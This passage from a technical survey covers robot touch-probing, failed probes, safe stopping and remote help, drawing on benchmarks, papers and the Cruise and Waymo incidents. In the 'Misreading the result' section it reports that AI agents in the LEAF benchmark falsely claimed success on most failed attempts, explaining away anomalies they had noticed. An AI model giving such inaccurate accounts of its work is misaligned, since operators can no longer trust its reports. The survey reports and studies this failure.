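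In simulations with five hole shapes, the average error in the estimated rotation was 96 degrees with the camera alone. It fell to 38 degrees when the robot probed according to its single best hypothesis, and to 31 degrees when it chose touches to maximise expected information gain. Most of the improvement came from touching the board rather than from using information gain to choose the touches. A real robot inserted the peg on 11 of 20 attempts with the chosen touches and on 6 of 20 with the camera alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

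Choosing which touch to make mattered more in *TAPNAV* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its humanoid walks through a building without cameras or lasers and touches the walls to work out where it is. If the robot's distance to a wall is uncertain by σ and a touch measures it to within σ_c, contact provides ½ log₂(1 + σ²/σ_c²) bits of information. With σ at 10 centimetres and σ_c at 2 centimetres, that is 2.4 bits. Reaching out and meeting nothing also provides information, because it rules out positions from which the hand would have hit a wall. The robot weights the information gained from each outcome by its probability and picks the arm and direction with the highest expected gain.

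In 80 simulated trials of each method, this robot reached its goal 95% of the time, compared with 78% when it touched in random directions, 39% when it worked through the directions in a fixed pattern, and 23% when it did not touch anything.

Both methods require a list of possibilities to choose between. Kamireddypalli and colleagues know the shape of the hole, and Liu and colleagues give their robot an accurate floor plan. In an unfamiliar storeroom, the correct explanation may not be on the list. If the robot considers only "light" and "heavy" but someone has bolted the carton to the floor, nudging it will make the robot more confident in a wrong answer.

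Information from a probe may also be useless. If going around the carton takes less time than pushing it, the robot should take the detour whether the carton is light or heavy.

### A nudge before a push

*Nudge Before You Push* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem very similar to the one in the storeroom. A four-legged robot with an arm patrols a site where boxes may block its route. The robot is allowed to push boxes of up to 3 kilograms but must leave heavier ones to people, even if it is strong enough to move them. Boxes that look identical may hold different loads.

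To nudge a box, the physical robot moves its arm forward at 3 centimetres per second until the fingertip makes contact, and rests there for 0.3 seconds. It then advances another 4 to 7 centimetres at 10 to 25 centimetres per second, pauses again and withdraws. The median nudge takes 2.6 seconds. A neural network called TacPhys estimates the mass of the box from the sequence of force measurements. It can also use camera images and the motion of the arm.

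Mass is hard to infer from force alone, because a sliding box's resistance is roughly its weight multiplied by the friction coefficient. A 2-kilogram box with a coefficient of 0.6 and a 4-kilogram box with a coefficient of 0.3 both resist with about 12 newtons, but the site's rule would allow the robot to push only the lighter one.

Li and colleagues trained TacPhys on simulated nudges in which a box's mass was unrelated to its size and appearance. After two nudges, its mass estimates were off by an average of 0.65 kilograms. They calculate that an ideal estimator that measured resistance perfectly but didn't know the friction would still be off by an average of 0.64 kilograms, so a larger network would probably add little. A second nudge on an adjacent side improved the estimates of both the mass and where the weight lay inside the box, but a second nudge on the same side did not help locate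 the weight.

The researchers then set each method's threshold so that it would wrongly clear about 3% of heavy boxes for pushing. At that setting, TacPhys rejected 5.5% of the boxes that the robot was allowed to push, a network that used only camera images of the nudge rejected 12.3%, and a rule based on average peak force rejected 28.7%. Seeing how a box responds to contact is therefore useful even without a sense of touch.

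They also simulated ten patrols in each of 300 layouts, with about six boxes in the way per layout. Between patrols, each box had a 30% chance of being replaced with a new one. A quarter of the narrow passages had no detour, so a robot that decided not to push had to wait five minutes for a person. The path saving in the table is for the last patrol, compared with always taking the detour.

| Policy | Path saving | Calls for help per patrol | Heavy boxes cleared for pushing | Failed pushes per layout |
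|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always detour | 0% | 0.26 | 0% | 0 |
| Try pushing, and remember failures | 5.6% | 0.11 | 55.5% | 2.6 |
| Nudge once, using the camera only | 5.8% | 0.12 | 4.3% | 0.39 |
| Nudge once, using touch and camera | 6.1% | 0.12 | 2.9% | 0.33 |
| Nudge twice, and push only if both results agree | 5.0% | 0.12 | 1.0% | 0.11 |
| Know the true mass | 6.8% | 0.11 | 0% | 0 |

Trying to push boxes without nudging them first saved almost as much distance as nudging first, and the robot needed no more help. The main benefit of nudging was that the robot pushed far fewer boxes it should have left alone.

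The robot also remembered the result of each nudge. Repeating the nudge on every visit increased the number of nudges by 45% without improving the decisions. But relying on a remembered result is safe only if the robot notices when someone replaces the box. The robot received a signal from the simulator when this happened. In a separate test without any of these signals, the share of heavy boxes cleared for pushing rose from 3.3% to 16.9%.

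### Results on the physical robot

The hardware results are weaker and depend heavily on the sensor. With an optical force-sensing fingertip, the median peak force ranged only from 10 to 19 newtons for objects between 0.7 and 13 kilograms, and a force threshold classified 17% of nudges correctly. Readings from a magnetic fingertip tracked mass much better.

With the magnetic fingertip and no further training on real nudges, TacPhys's mass estimates had average errors of 0.3 to 1.1 kilograms on containers of up to 2.8 kilograms. Above 4 kilograms, its errors ranged from 1.9 to 7.2 kilograms because the sensor distinguished heavy loads poorly. Li and colleagues therefore also tested a simple threshold on the rise in force, which they calibrated with boxes of known mass. The threshold made the right decision for 93.5% of 262 pairs of nudges, but three quarters of those pairs came from a single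 light cube. On the other containers, it was right 86.4% of the time, compared with 71.2% for always refusing to push.

With this threshold, the robot wrongly cleared heavy containers in 8 of 47 cases. When it acted only if both nudges agreed, it decided in 33 of those cases and wrongly cleared one. However, this rule also left 20% of the light containers unpushed, compared with 4% without it.

In the only live test, the robot stood still and nudged two unfamiliar, identical-looking boxes weighing 1.5 and 5.3 kilograms. Using a threshold on peak force, it decided correctly in 15 of 20 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. Its mistakes depended on the floor. It cleared the heavy box twice on a plastic sheet, where boxes slide easily, and refused the light box three times on carpet. Separate thresholds for the two floors would have given 19 correct decisions,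 but the researchers chose those thresholds after seeing the results. TacPhys later processed recordings of the trials and estimated the heavy box at only 1.3 to 2.4 kilograms, so it would have cleared that box every time.

Even a perfect estimate of mass would not protect the glass in the storeroom, because a carton of wine glasses may weigh 2 kilograms, and the site's rule would let the robot push it.

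### When a nudge is worth the time

Before touching a new box, the planner in *Nudge Before You Push* decides whether a nudge is likely to pay for itself. It nudges the box if

p(C_D − C_P)R > C_N.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | The chance, before any contact, that the box is light enough to push | 0.5 |
| C_D | The cost of a detour or of waiting for help | 40 seconds |
| C_P | The cost of pushing the box out of the way | 15 seconds |
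| R | The number of visits for which the result will be useful | 1 |
| C_N | The cost of the nudge | 2.6 seconds |

In the example, the robot would save 25 seconds if the box is light. When p is 0.5, the expected saving is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 seconds, which is more than 2.6 seconds, so the nudge is worthwhile. When p is 0.1, the expected saving is only 2.5 seconds, so the robot should take the detour without touching the box. The expected saving equals 2.6 seconds when p is 0.104.

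Repeated visits can change the decision. The planner sets R to the number of remaining patrols or to 1 divided by the chance of replacement, whichever is smaller. With a 30% chance of replacement and many patrols to come, R is 3.3. The expected saving is then 8.3 seconds even at p = 0.1, so the robot should nudge the box.

The rule leaves out any harm the nudge does. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only boxes that the robot has permission to nudge at the site. Without such permission, the right-hand side would need another term, the probability of damage multiplied by its severity in seconds. Suppose one carton in 200 holds something that a nudge would break, and an engineer judges each breakage to be as bad as losing an hour. The expected harm is 3,600 / 200 = 18 seconds. Adding the 2.6 seconds for the nudge gives 20.6 seconds, so the nudge is no longer worthwhile even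 at p = 0.5.

The rule also relies on the nudge result being correct. If the result is wrongly "heavy", the robot would lose the saving, and a wrong "light" could lead it to make a push that the site forbids.

### Walking as a continuous probe

A walking robot touches the ground at every step, so its policy can learn about the ground without a separate probe. Kumar, Fu and colleagues used this idea in *RMA* (2021), short for rapid motor adaptation. They trained a walking policy in simulation, where it received a compressed description of conditions such as friction, payload and motor strength. A real robot cannot measure these conditions directly, so a second network was trained to estimate the description from the last half second of joint measurements and commands. If a foot slides further than it should after a command, for example, the estimate changes and the robot adjusts its gait.

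Policies that use recent movements in this way are now common. The humanoid in *TAPNAV* combines both kinds of probing. Its walking policy receives a short history of joint positions, joint speeds and earlier commands, while a separate planner chooses deliberate touches to locate the robot. Liu and colleagues did not test what the walking policy infers from its history.

Implicit probing takes no extra time, but the robot does not do it deliberately, and it learns about the ground only from steps it has already taken. The robot can often shift its weight after a small slip on a slippery floor, but it finds out that a rotten board is weak only by standing on it. Its estimate of the ground can also be wrong when the ground is unlike anything in the simulation.

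Some manipulation policies also use a history of observations. DM0.5-MEM, a VLA that *LEAF* tested, receives up to 32 earlier camera images, one per second. It solved 5 of 31 test cases on the first attempt with this history and none without it. This does not show that the policy learns from contact, since removing an input it always had in training could harm it for other reasons. But a policy that receives only the current image cannot use what a nudge revealed once the effect is out of view.

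### Failing to probe

A robot that is free to choose its own probes can fail in four ways. It may not probe at all, misread the result, do damage with the probe, or keep probing until it has no time left for the task.

*LEAF*, a benchmark from November 2026, shows how often robot agents fail to probe when they need to. It has 40 simulated tasks, each with at least one hidden trap. In one task, the robot must put cubes into a box covered by a nearly invisible lid. In another, it must stack four boxes, one of which is an empty carton that collapses under load. For every version of every task, the researchers checked that a program given information about the trap could succeed and that a standard program without it would fail.

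Most of the tests used general-purpose AI models that view camera images and send movement commands to a robot arm. Each agent had up to three attempts. The researchers also fine-tuned two vision-language-action models (VLAs) on 511 recordings of successful runs and tested them on 31 new versions of the tasks, so their scores are only roughly comparable to the agents'.

| Policy | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts |
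|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| DM0.5-MEM (fine-tuned VLA) | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| π0.5 (fine-tuned VLA) | 6.5% | 22.6% |

The two leading agents often corrected visible errors within the first attempt. They did much worse when the trap lay in an object's shape or physical properties, with first-attempt success rates of 20% and 33% respectively.

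Agents often kept the same assumptions after a failed attempt. In 36 attempts at the task with the clear lid, no agent removed the lid. In the stacking task, agents that had collapsed the empty carton collapsed it again on the next attempt in 15 of 17 cases. Pressing lightly on each box could have shown which one was empty. The agents more often changed their speed or shifted their movements slightly, as if the only problem had been poor execution.

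To test whether agents struggled to understand the trap or to deal with it, the researchers restarted them from failed first attempts and gave them different amounts of information. When told only that the previous attempt had failed, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 43% of retries, GPT-6 Astra in 29% and Sonnet 5.5 in 28%. Telling them the hidden cause raised these rates to 93%, 71% and 61%. These figures come from only 14 to 18 failed attempts per model, each retried twice, but the improvement is large for all three. The best agents could usually carry out a solution once they knew what was wrong.

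Agents sometimes probe without being told to. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent controlled a real arm that had to insert pegs into a transparent board. The agent closed the gripper and lowered it in steps of 1.5 millimetres until the measured force changed by 3 to 4 newtons. It touched the table in three places and found a slope of 3.4 millimetres over 10 centimetres. It also measured the board's height as 24.7 millimetres, against 25 millimetres in the design. The task description had warned the agent that the camera's depth measurements were inaccurate at close range, whereas the agents in *LEAF* had no warning about their traps.

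### Misreading the result

Accidental contact can provide the same information as a deliberate probe, but only if the robot interprets it correctly. In one run of the task with the clear lid, Opus 5.5 tried to lower a cube to 4.5 centimetres, but the gripper stopped at 6.1 centimetres. The agent concluded that the cube had grazed the wall of the box, moved it inwards and tried again. When the gripper stopped at the same height, the agent decided that the cube had reached the floor of the box.

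In another run, the agent started with the information that a cube released over that box would stop on a lid. It closed the empty gripper and lowered it slowly, and the gripper again stopped at 6.1 centimetres. This time the agent used the measurement to place the gripper just below the edge of the lid, slid the lid off and put both cubes in the box. The contact readings were the same in both runs, but only the second agent had a specific explanation to test.

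*LEAF* reports that agents claimed success in 85% of failed attempts at two tasks with hard-to-see obstacles, including the one with the clear lid. In 69% of the false claims by the two leading models, the agent had noticed something odd and explained it away. Telling Opus 5.5 to check every goal before finishing raised its success rate only from 0% to 13%, while telling it the cause raised the rate to 88%.

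Touch sensors do not remove this problem. In *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra images from the touch-sensitive fingertips of a simulated robot. The model also saw a few successful demonstrations of each task. Touch raised its average success rate from 76.3% to 93.8% on one set of eight tasks and from 80.6% to 81.8% on another set of eleven. But success fell from 50% to 40% when the robot had to sort objects by weight.

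In three of the weight-sorting scenes, the model succeeded with cameras alone by loosening its grip slightly and watching the object slip. When it also had touch images, it misclassified the same heavy objects because the fingertip images changed only a little and it treated this as a sign of low weight. The amount of change also depends on how the fingers hold the object and move. With ten scenes per task, the overall drop from 50% to 40% could be chance, but the recordings show how extra information can lead a model to abandon a probe that worked.

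A robot's probe results are easier to compare if it probes the same way each time, and somewhat less ambiguous if it calibrates the probe where it works. The nudging robot, for example, needed a different threshold for each floor. In an unfamiliar storeroom, it could calibrate by first nudging an object of known weight, if it carried one.

### Probes that do harm

A probe may cause the damage it is meant to prevent. In another task from Yang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had to classify an object as hard or soft. After lifting the object, the model relaxed its grip to test how the contact changed, and the object began to slip. The model tightened its grip in time and classified the object correctly. The same probe would be a bad idea with a glass jar held high above the floor. Relaxing the grip a centimetre above the table would provide much the same information with far less risk.

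A force limit makes probing safer but can produce a wrong result. In the real-robot demonstrations by Yuan and Holladay, the robot pushes an object, and if the force exceeds 10 newtons without movement, it withdraws and records the object as immovable. By that rule, a 2-kilogram carton with a friction coefficient of 0.6 would count as immovable, because it takes about 12 newtons to slide. This error only makes the robot too cautious, but the limit offers less protection to an object that breaks at 5 newtons.

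Some tasks don't allow a trial run. One task in *LEAF* requires the robot to pull a board out from under a cube and allows only one pull per attempt, so a gentle test pull would count as the attempt. The robot would have to learn about the friction in some other way or rely on its first guess.

An object may also move while the robot is measuring it. When the agent studied by Huang and colleagues attempted the tightest peg holes, the board shifted on the table, so the positions the agent had measured no longer applied. The agent asked the operator to tape the board down.

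### Probing for too long

Each probe uses time that the robot may need for the task. In one run from Yang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had to find an empty can among similar ones and move it within 400 actions. It repeatedly lifted the cans to compare them, but it changed its grip between lifts, which made the results harder to compare. It picked the correct can at action 370, began the final lift at action 390, and ran out of actions before moving the can. Over ten scenes of this task, the success rate was 70% with cameras alone and 50% with cameras and touch.

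In a failed attempt to insert an HDMI plug, the model used all 600 actions. It detected that something was blocking the plug and changed the depth and angle several times. These changes never established which explanation for the blockage was correct, so the model later went back to approaches it had already tried. Many probes can reveal little if none distinguishes between the competing explanations.

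The more traditional systems have explicit rules for stopping. The humanoid in *TAPNAV* moves on when no available touch has an expected gain above a set threshold. Yuan and Holladay's planner records whether the robot has tested each property and, separately, whether the result was positive. If it stored only positive results, it could not distinguish a locked drawer from an untested one and might keep pulling the handle.

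In Li and colleagues' method, the robot repeats a nudge only if its mass estimate from the first is close enough to the 3-kilogram limit that a typical error could change the decision. This took 6.6 nudges per layout, compared with 10.2 when the robot always nudged twice. It kept the 6.1% path saving of a single nudge and reduced failed pushes from 0.33 to 0.26 per layout.

### Instructions and training

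*LEAF* tested whether written instructions could improve probing. It added five rules to the prompt for GPT-6.1-Sol and called the result LEAF-Lite. One rule requires a small, reversible test before any action that is hard to undo, and another requires a test whenever a movement ends unexpectedly. The other three cover checking finished steps, checking the scene after each release, and changing an important choice after a failure.

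These rules raised success within three attempts from 75.0% to 90.0% and cut the text and images the model had to process by about 30%. First-attempt success rose from 47.5% to 52.5%, a difference of only six cases out of 120. The researchers introduced all five rules together, so the result does not show how much the probes contributed. RPent, a different system that also tells the agent to keep notes and change an important choice after each failure, reached 84.2% within three attempts. More than half of the improvement may therefore have come from rules unrelated to probing.

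Training VLAs to probe may be harder. The two VLAs in *LEAF* learned from successful recordings, and on the first attempt they solved at most 8.3% of the test cases with hidden physical properties. A recording of a robot lifting a bar at its balance point shows where that bar balances, but the next bar may have its weight at the other end. Adding recordings of failures, labelled as failures, reduced the number of cases solved within three attempts from 7 to 2 out of 31 for π0.5 and from 6 to 1 for DM0.5-MEM. The total amount of training stayed the same, so each policy saw fewer successes, which may explain part of the drop.

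For a frozen VLA, an engineer can leave the decision to probe to a separate planner, as Li and colleagues do, or to a general-purpose model. A planner can act quickly but is limited to the probes that someone has programmed. A general-purpose model can devise a probe for an unexpected situation, but GPT-6 Astra's median response time in the touch experiments was 14 seconds. That delay is acceptable when a closed carton is standing in an empty aisle, but too long once the carton has started to tip.

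## Stopping and asking for help

A robot that can neither continue nor recover by itself needs a fallback, usually stopping, calling a person, or both. Stopping is safe only under certain conditions, each of which can fail. The storeroom robot, for example, can stand in front of the carton for an hour without breaking anything if it is stable, nobody needs the aisle and someone eventually comes.

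### Passive motion safety

*Motion Safety with People* (Fraichard, 2015) explains that no robot can guarantee it will never collide with a person. To prove a path safe, the robot would have to allow for everything people might do, and the area a walking person could reach grows until it fills the room. Predicting where people will probably go can reduce the risk of a collision but not eliminate it.

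Fraichard therefore recommends a weaker promise that a robot can keep. Under passive motion safety, if a collision occurs, the robot is at rest when it happens. The robot then has to look ahead only as far as the time it needs to brake. Suppose it moves at speed v and brakes at a, and a person might walk towards it at speed w. Braking takes v/a seconds, so the gap between them must be at least

d = v²/(2a) + wv/a.

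A robot moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared takes 1 second and 0.5 metres to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time, so the gap must be at least 2 metres when braking starts. If the person is only 1 metre away, the robot may move at no more than 0.56 metres per second.

People can also step out from behind a rack. The programme for the 2011 Robotics: Science and Systems workshop *Guaranteeing Motion Safety for Robots* describes PassAvoid, Fraichard and Bouraine's method for robots with a limited field of view in unknown places. At each time step, PassAvoid picks a command that keeps the robot in passively safe states.

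This guarantee suits learned policies better than most because a separate safety filter can enforce it whatever the policy proposes, using a distance sensor, a measured braking rate and an upper limit on walking speed. But Fraichard's analysis excludes brake failures, software bugs and sensing errors, so engineers have to deal with those separately.

Passive motion safety also doesn't cover what happens after the robot stops. A robot satisfies the definition even if it stops in front of a fire exit, or in a dark aisle where a person can trip over it or a loaded trolley may be unable to stop before hitting it.

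### The freezing robot problem

A robot that only takes completely safe paths may never move. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called this the freezing robot problem. In a dense enough crowd, the planner classifies every path as unsafe, and the robot halts or makes needless detours.

Suppose a person stands 6 metres from a robot in a narrow aisle and could walk at 1.5 metres per second in any direction. Within four seconds, the person could reach any point in the aisle between them and the robot. Every route past the person takes longer than four seconds, so a planner that accounts for every possible movement will reject every route.

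Trautman and Krause argue that more accurate predictions of each person's path would not be enough. If two people walk towards the robot side by side, they may fill the aisle, and even a perfect forecast of where they would walk without the robot would show no gap. But they would probably make room for the robot. Their planner therefore predicts the paths of the robot and the people jointly, and assigns a low probability to combinations in which they come too close to each other.

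*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested an extended version of the method in 488 runs in a cafeteria. At densities near one person per square metre, it did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the extended version. The method relies on people noticing the robot and being able to step aside, so it offers less protection to someone carrying a tall box that blocks their view.

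A VLA always outputs an action, so it doesn't freeze for lack of a path. But a safety filter around the VLA can stall the robot by rejecting one action after another, as UNISafe sometimes did.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls a safe stop for an automated vehicle the minimal risk condition. The 2021 edition defines it as a stable, stopped condition that a user or the automated system brings the vehicle to in order to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. According to the US accident investigator NTSB, a Level 4 system, which drives without human intervention within set areas or conditions, must reach this condition by itself.

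The definition does not specify how low the risk has to be. Smith has argued for four years, including in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that the standard needs a minimum requirement. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in an active lane while waiting for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3, where the system may still need a person to take over.

Regulators face the same gap. According to the database GlobalAutoRegs, a United Nations forum adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving in June 2026. Two months earlier, SAE's comment *ADS* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not define an unsafe stopping place or require a report when a car stopped in one. The draft also did not require reports of conflicts that arose while a car was stopping. The term "minimal risk condition" may change as well, since GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* lists a proposal for a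 related UN regulation that uses "mitigated risk condition".

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, moving about 20 feet at 7 miles per hour, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles order that suspended Cruise's permits.

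In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that November, Cruise explained that the car's collision detection software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The software therefore commanded the car to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. The recall covered 950 cars.

The assumption that the car could recognise its situation was wrong. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape along the side, because a car left in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. With a person under the car, staying in the lane was much safer. Neither definition of a safe stop would have prevented the second movement, because passive motion safety applies to the moment of collision, and the minimal risk condition describes where a vehicle ends up without ruling out harm on the way there.

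A simpler rule would be to stay still after any contact until a person has checked around and under the vehicle. That would work even if the software misclassified the impact, but it would leave cars blocking traffic after minor scrapes.

### Waymo's stalled cars in December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. The transport authority SFCTA reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

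According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them in one day. But they sometimes sent requests to remote workers to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and had the cars pull over and park.

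Stopping to ask for help assumes that a person is within reach and that standing still is safe for everyone nearby. Here, both assumptions failed together. One car pausing at an intersection for a minute is a nuisance, but hundreds can trap each other, and Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others.

The connection may also fail in an emergency. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power outage also knocked out cellular networks, although Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Carnegie Mellon University engineer Philip Koopman says regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake.

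### Robots that fall when they stop

A car with its motor off stays where it is. A two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting the power can make it fall. Suppose its weight acts at a height h of 1 metre and starts a distance x₀ away from the balance point. If the robot tips like a rigid pole, this distance grows roughly as

x(t) = x₀ cosh(t√(g/h)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 2-centimetre offset becomes 5 centimetres after half a second and 23 centimetres after one second, which is probably beyond the toes. Without power, the knees may also buckle before then.

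A category 0 emergency stop cuts a machine's power at once. A category 1 stop first brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that an earlier version of the company's humanoid, Digit, relied on a safety controller outside its body and fell if communication with that controller failed. The company then put a dedicated safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop. Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. Even so, Agility kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers.

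In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. It watches for people and can avoid them, stop or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. A low posture with a wide base keeps the robot's weight over its points of contact, so it can stay up without active balancing. It also has less far to fall. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027 (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). Legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

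If kneeling took two seconds, the robot would have to detect a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second from at least 3 metres away to finish before they arrived. Someone who appeared round a corner 1 metre away would arrive in 0.7 seconds. Kneeling also requires working motors, power and balance control, so a fault in any of these could still make the robot fall. An engineer can at least ensure that kneeling doesn't depend on the learned policy, as Agility does with a separate safety computer that steps in when the main control system makes a bad decision.

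Safety standards for robots that must balance to stay upright are still unfinished. According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, which the trade body MTA circulated, the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, and those for industrial robots do not cover the risks of moving around. The new standard is meant to fill this gap. As of June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it as a committee draft under review (stage 30.20), with the enquiry, approval and publication stages still to come. It will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover homes or shops. China's industry ministry is seeking comments on plans for several mandatory humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*.

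### KnowNo and the choice of when to ask

If stopping may be unsafe and people have limited time, a robot has to choose its questions carefully. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, an influential early method designed for robots whose next step comes from a language model. In one example, a person asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one.

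1. The language model proposes several possible next steps, and the software adds an option for "none of these".
2. The model gives a probability for each option.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold, which conformal calibration sets using situations with known correct answers.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

Suppose the storeroom robot's model gives 50% to pushing the carton, 30% to taking another aisle, 15% to waiting and 5% to none of these. With a threshold of 25%, two options remain and the robot asks for help. With a threshold of 35%, only pushing remains, so it pushes the carton.

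If the engineer calibrates for 90% success, the options kept will include the correct one in at least 90% of new situations, on average. The robot then makes the right choice at least that often, if the person always answers correctly. To raise the target to 99%, the engineer has to lower the threshold, so the robot asks more often.

The guarantee depends on new situations resembling the calibration examples, but those in an unfamiliar storeroom may not. Ren and colleagues also assume that the language model's input describes the relevant objects correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The description "closed carton", for example, omits the glass inside. Because the guarantee counts all errors equally, the 10% of choices that are wrong could include every choice that breaks a carton.

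### How many questions are enough

With KnowNo, the robot may have to keep asking indefinitely. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) study whether a learner can ask less and less often without causing a catastrophe. At each step, the learner either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over the whole run. A 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step gives only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 1,000 steps.

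Their first result is that, without further assumptions, any algorithm either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, suppose a robot meets 1,000 kinds of carton, each with one right action and one wrong one, and learning about one kind reveals nothing about the others. If it asks about 100 kinds, it has to guess for the other 900 and will be wrong about 450 times. If each wrong action has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the robot has about a 1% chance of avoiding one.

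The positive result needs two assumptions. First, the mentor's behaviour must be simple enough for a standard algorithm to learn in settings where mistakes are not catastrophic. Second, advice must carry over to similar situations. If the learner uses the mentor's action for situation s′ in situation s, the chance of avoiding catastrophe may fall by at most L times the distance between s and s′. For example, if distance is the difference in carton height and L is 0.1 percentage points per centimetre, reusing advice about a carton 3 centimetres taller lowers that chance by at most 0.3 percentage points.

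Under these assumptions, the learner asks for help when no advice from a similar enough situation supports its intended action. As the run gets longer, the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero, and so does the gap between its chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's. In the later work on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues extended this kind of guarantee to worlds where the learner's actions change the situations it meets next.

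The share of questions may shrink slowly, because the number of distinct situations multiplies with every relevant feature, as in a reachability grid. The second assumption can fail outright for a policy that sees only images, since two cartons that look identical may need opposite treatment. The theory also assumes that the mentor always answers, but requests to the people at Waymo had to wait in a queue.

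### When many robots ask at once

Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). How often the cars request help is not public. Waymo and six other companies refused to tell US Senator Edward J. Markey, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The request rates in the following example are therefore assumptions.

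Suppose that on an ordinary day each car asks for help once an hour and each answer takes one minute. That makes 50 requests a minute, so 50 of the 70 workers are busy on average. If the cars need help at independent times, they seldom have to wait.

Now suppose a power cut makes 1,500 cars ask for help at the same time. The workers answer 70 requests a minute, so the last car waits about 1,500 / 70 = 21.4 minutes. If each car asked only once, the queue would then be gone. But suppose each car reaches another dark signal after three minutes of driving and asks again. In each 21.4-minute round, a car then drives for three minutes, gets help for one and waits for the other 17.4.

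| How often a car asks | Driving time between requests | Average wait with 70 workers | Workers needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every dark signal | 3 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 375 |
| At every third | 9 minutes | 11.4 minutes | 150 |
| At every tenth | 30 minutes | Close to zero | 49 |

Having cars ask for help less often reduces waits far more than modest hiring does. Doubling the staff to 140 would still leave a wait of 6.7 minutes at every signal. This supports Waymo's decision to send its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively.

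Since all the cars send the same question, one answer could also serve the whole fleet, but a wrong answer would then reach every car. For example, "Treat it as a four-way stop" would be bad advice at an intersection where a police officer is directing traffic, as Waymo says officers had to do during the outage.

Robots that share a learned policy are especially prone to surges in help requests. If a supplier changes its packaging overnight, every robot with the same weights may need help with the unfamiliar cartons the next morning. A staffing plan based on average demand would not account for such a surge, so an engineer should also test how the fleet behaves when most of its robots ask for help at once and nobody answers.

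### The case for remote help, and its limits

Remote workers can recognise things that a policy has never encountered, and a few can support a large fleet because most robots need no help at any given moment. Waymo's remote workers answer specific questions, and the car's software can reject their advice. They do not drive or continuously monitor the cars. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, but had done so only in training.

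This division of labour reduces the problem of delay. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad. With the longer delay, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour would cover about 7 metres during the round trip, even if the person replied instantly. For a stopped car, that half-second hardly matters, and the time a person takes to understand the scene matters more. But this kind of help is too slow to save a carton that has begun to tip.

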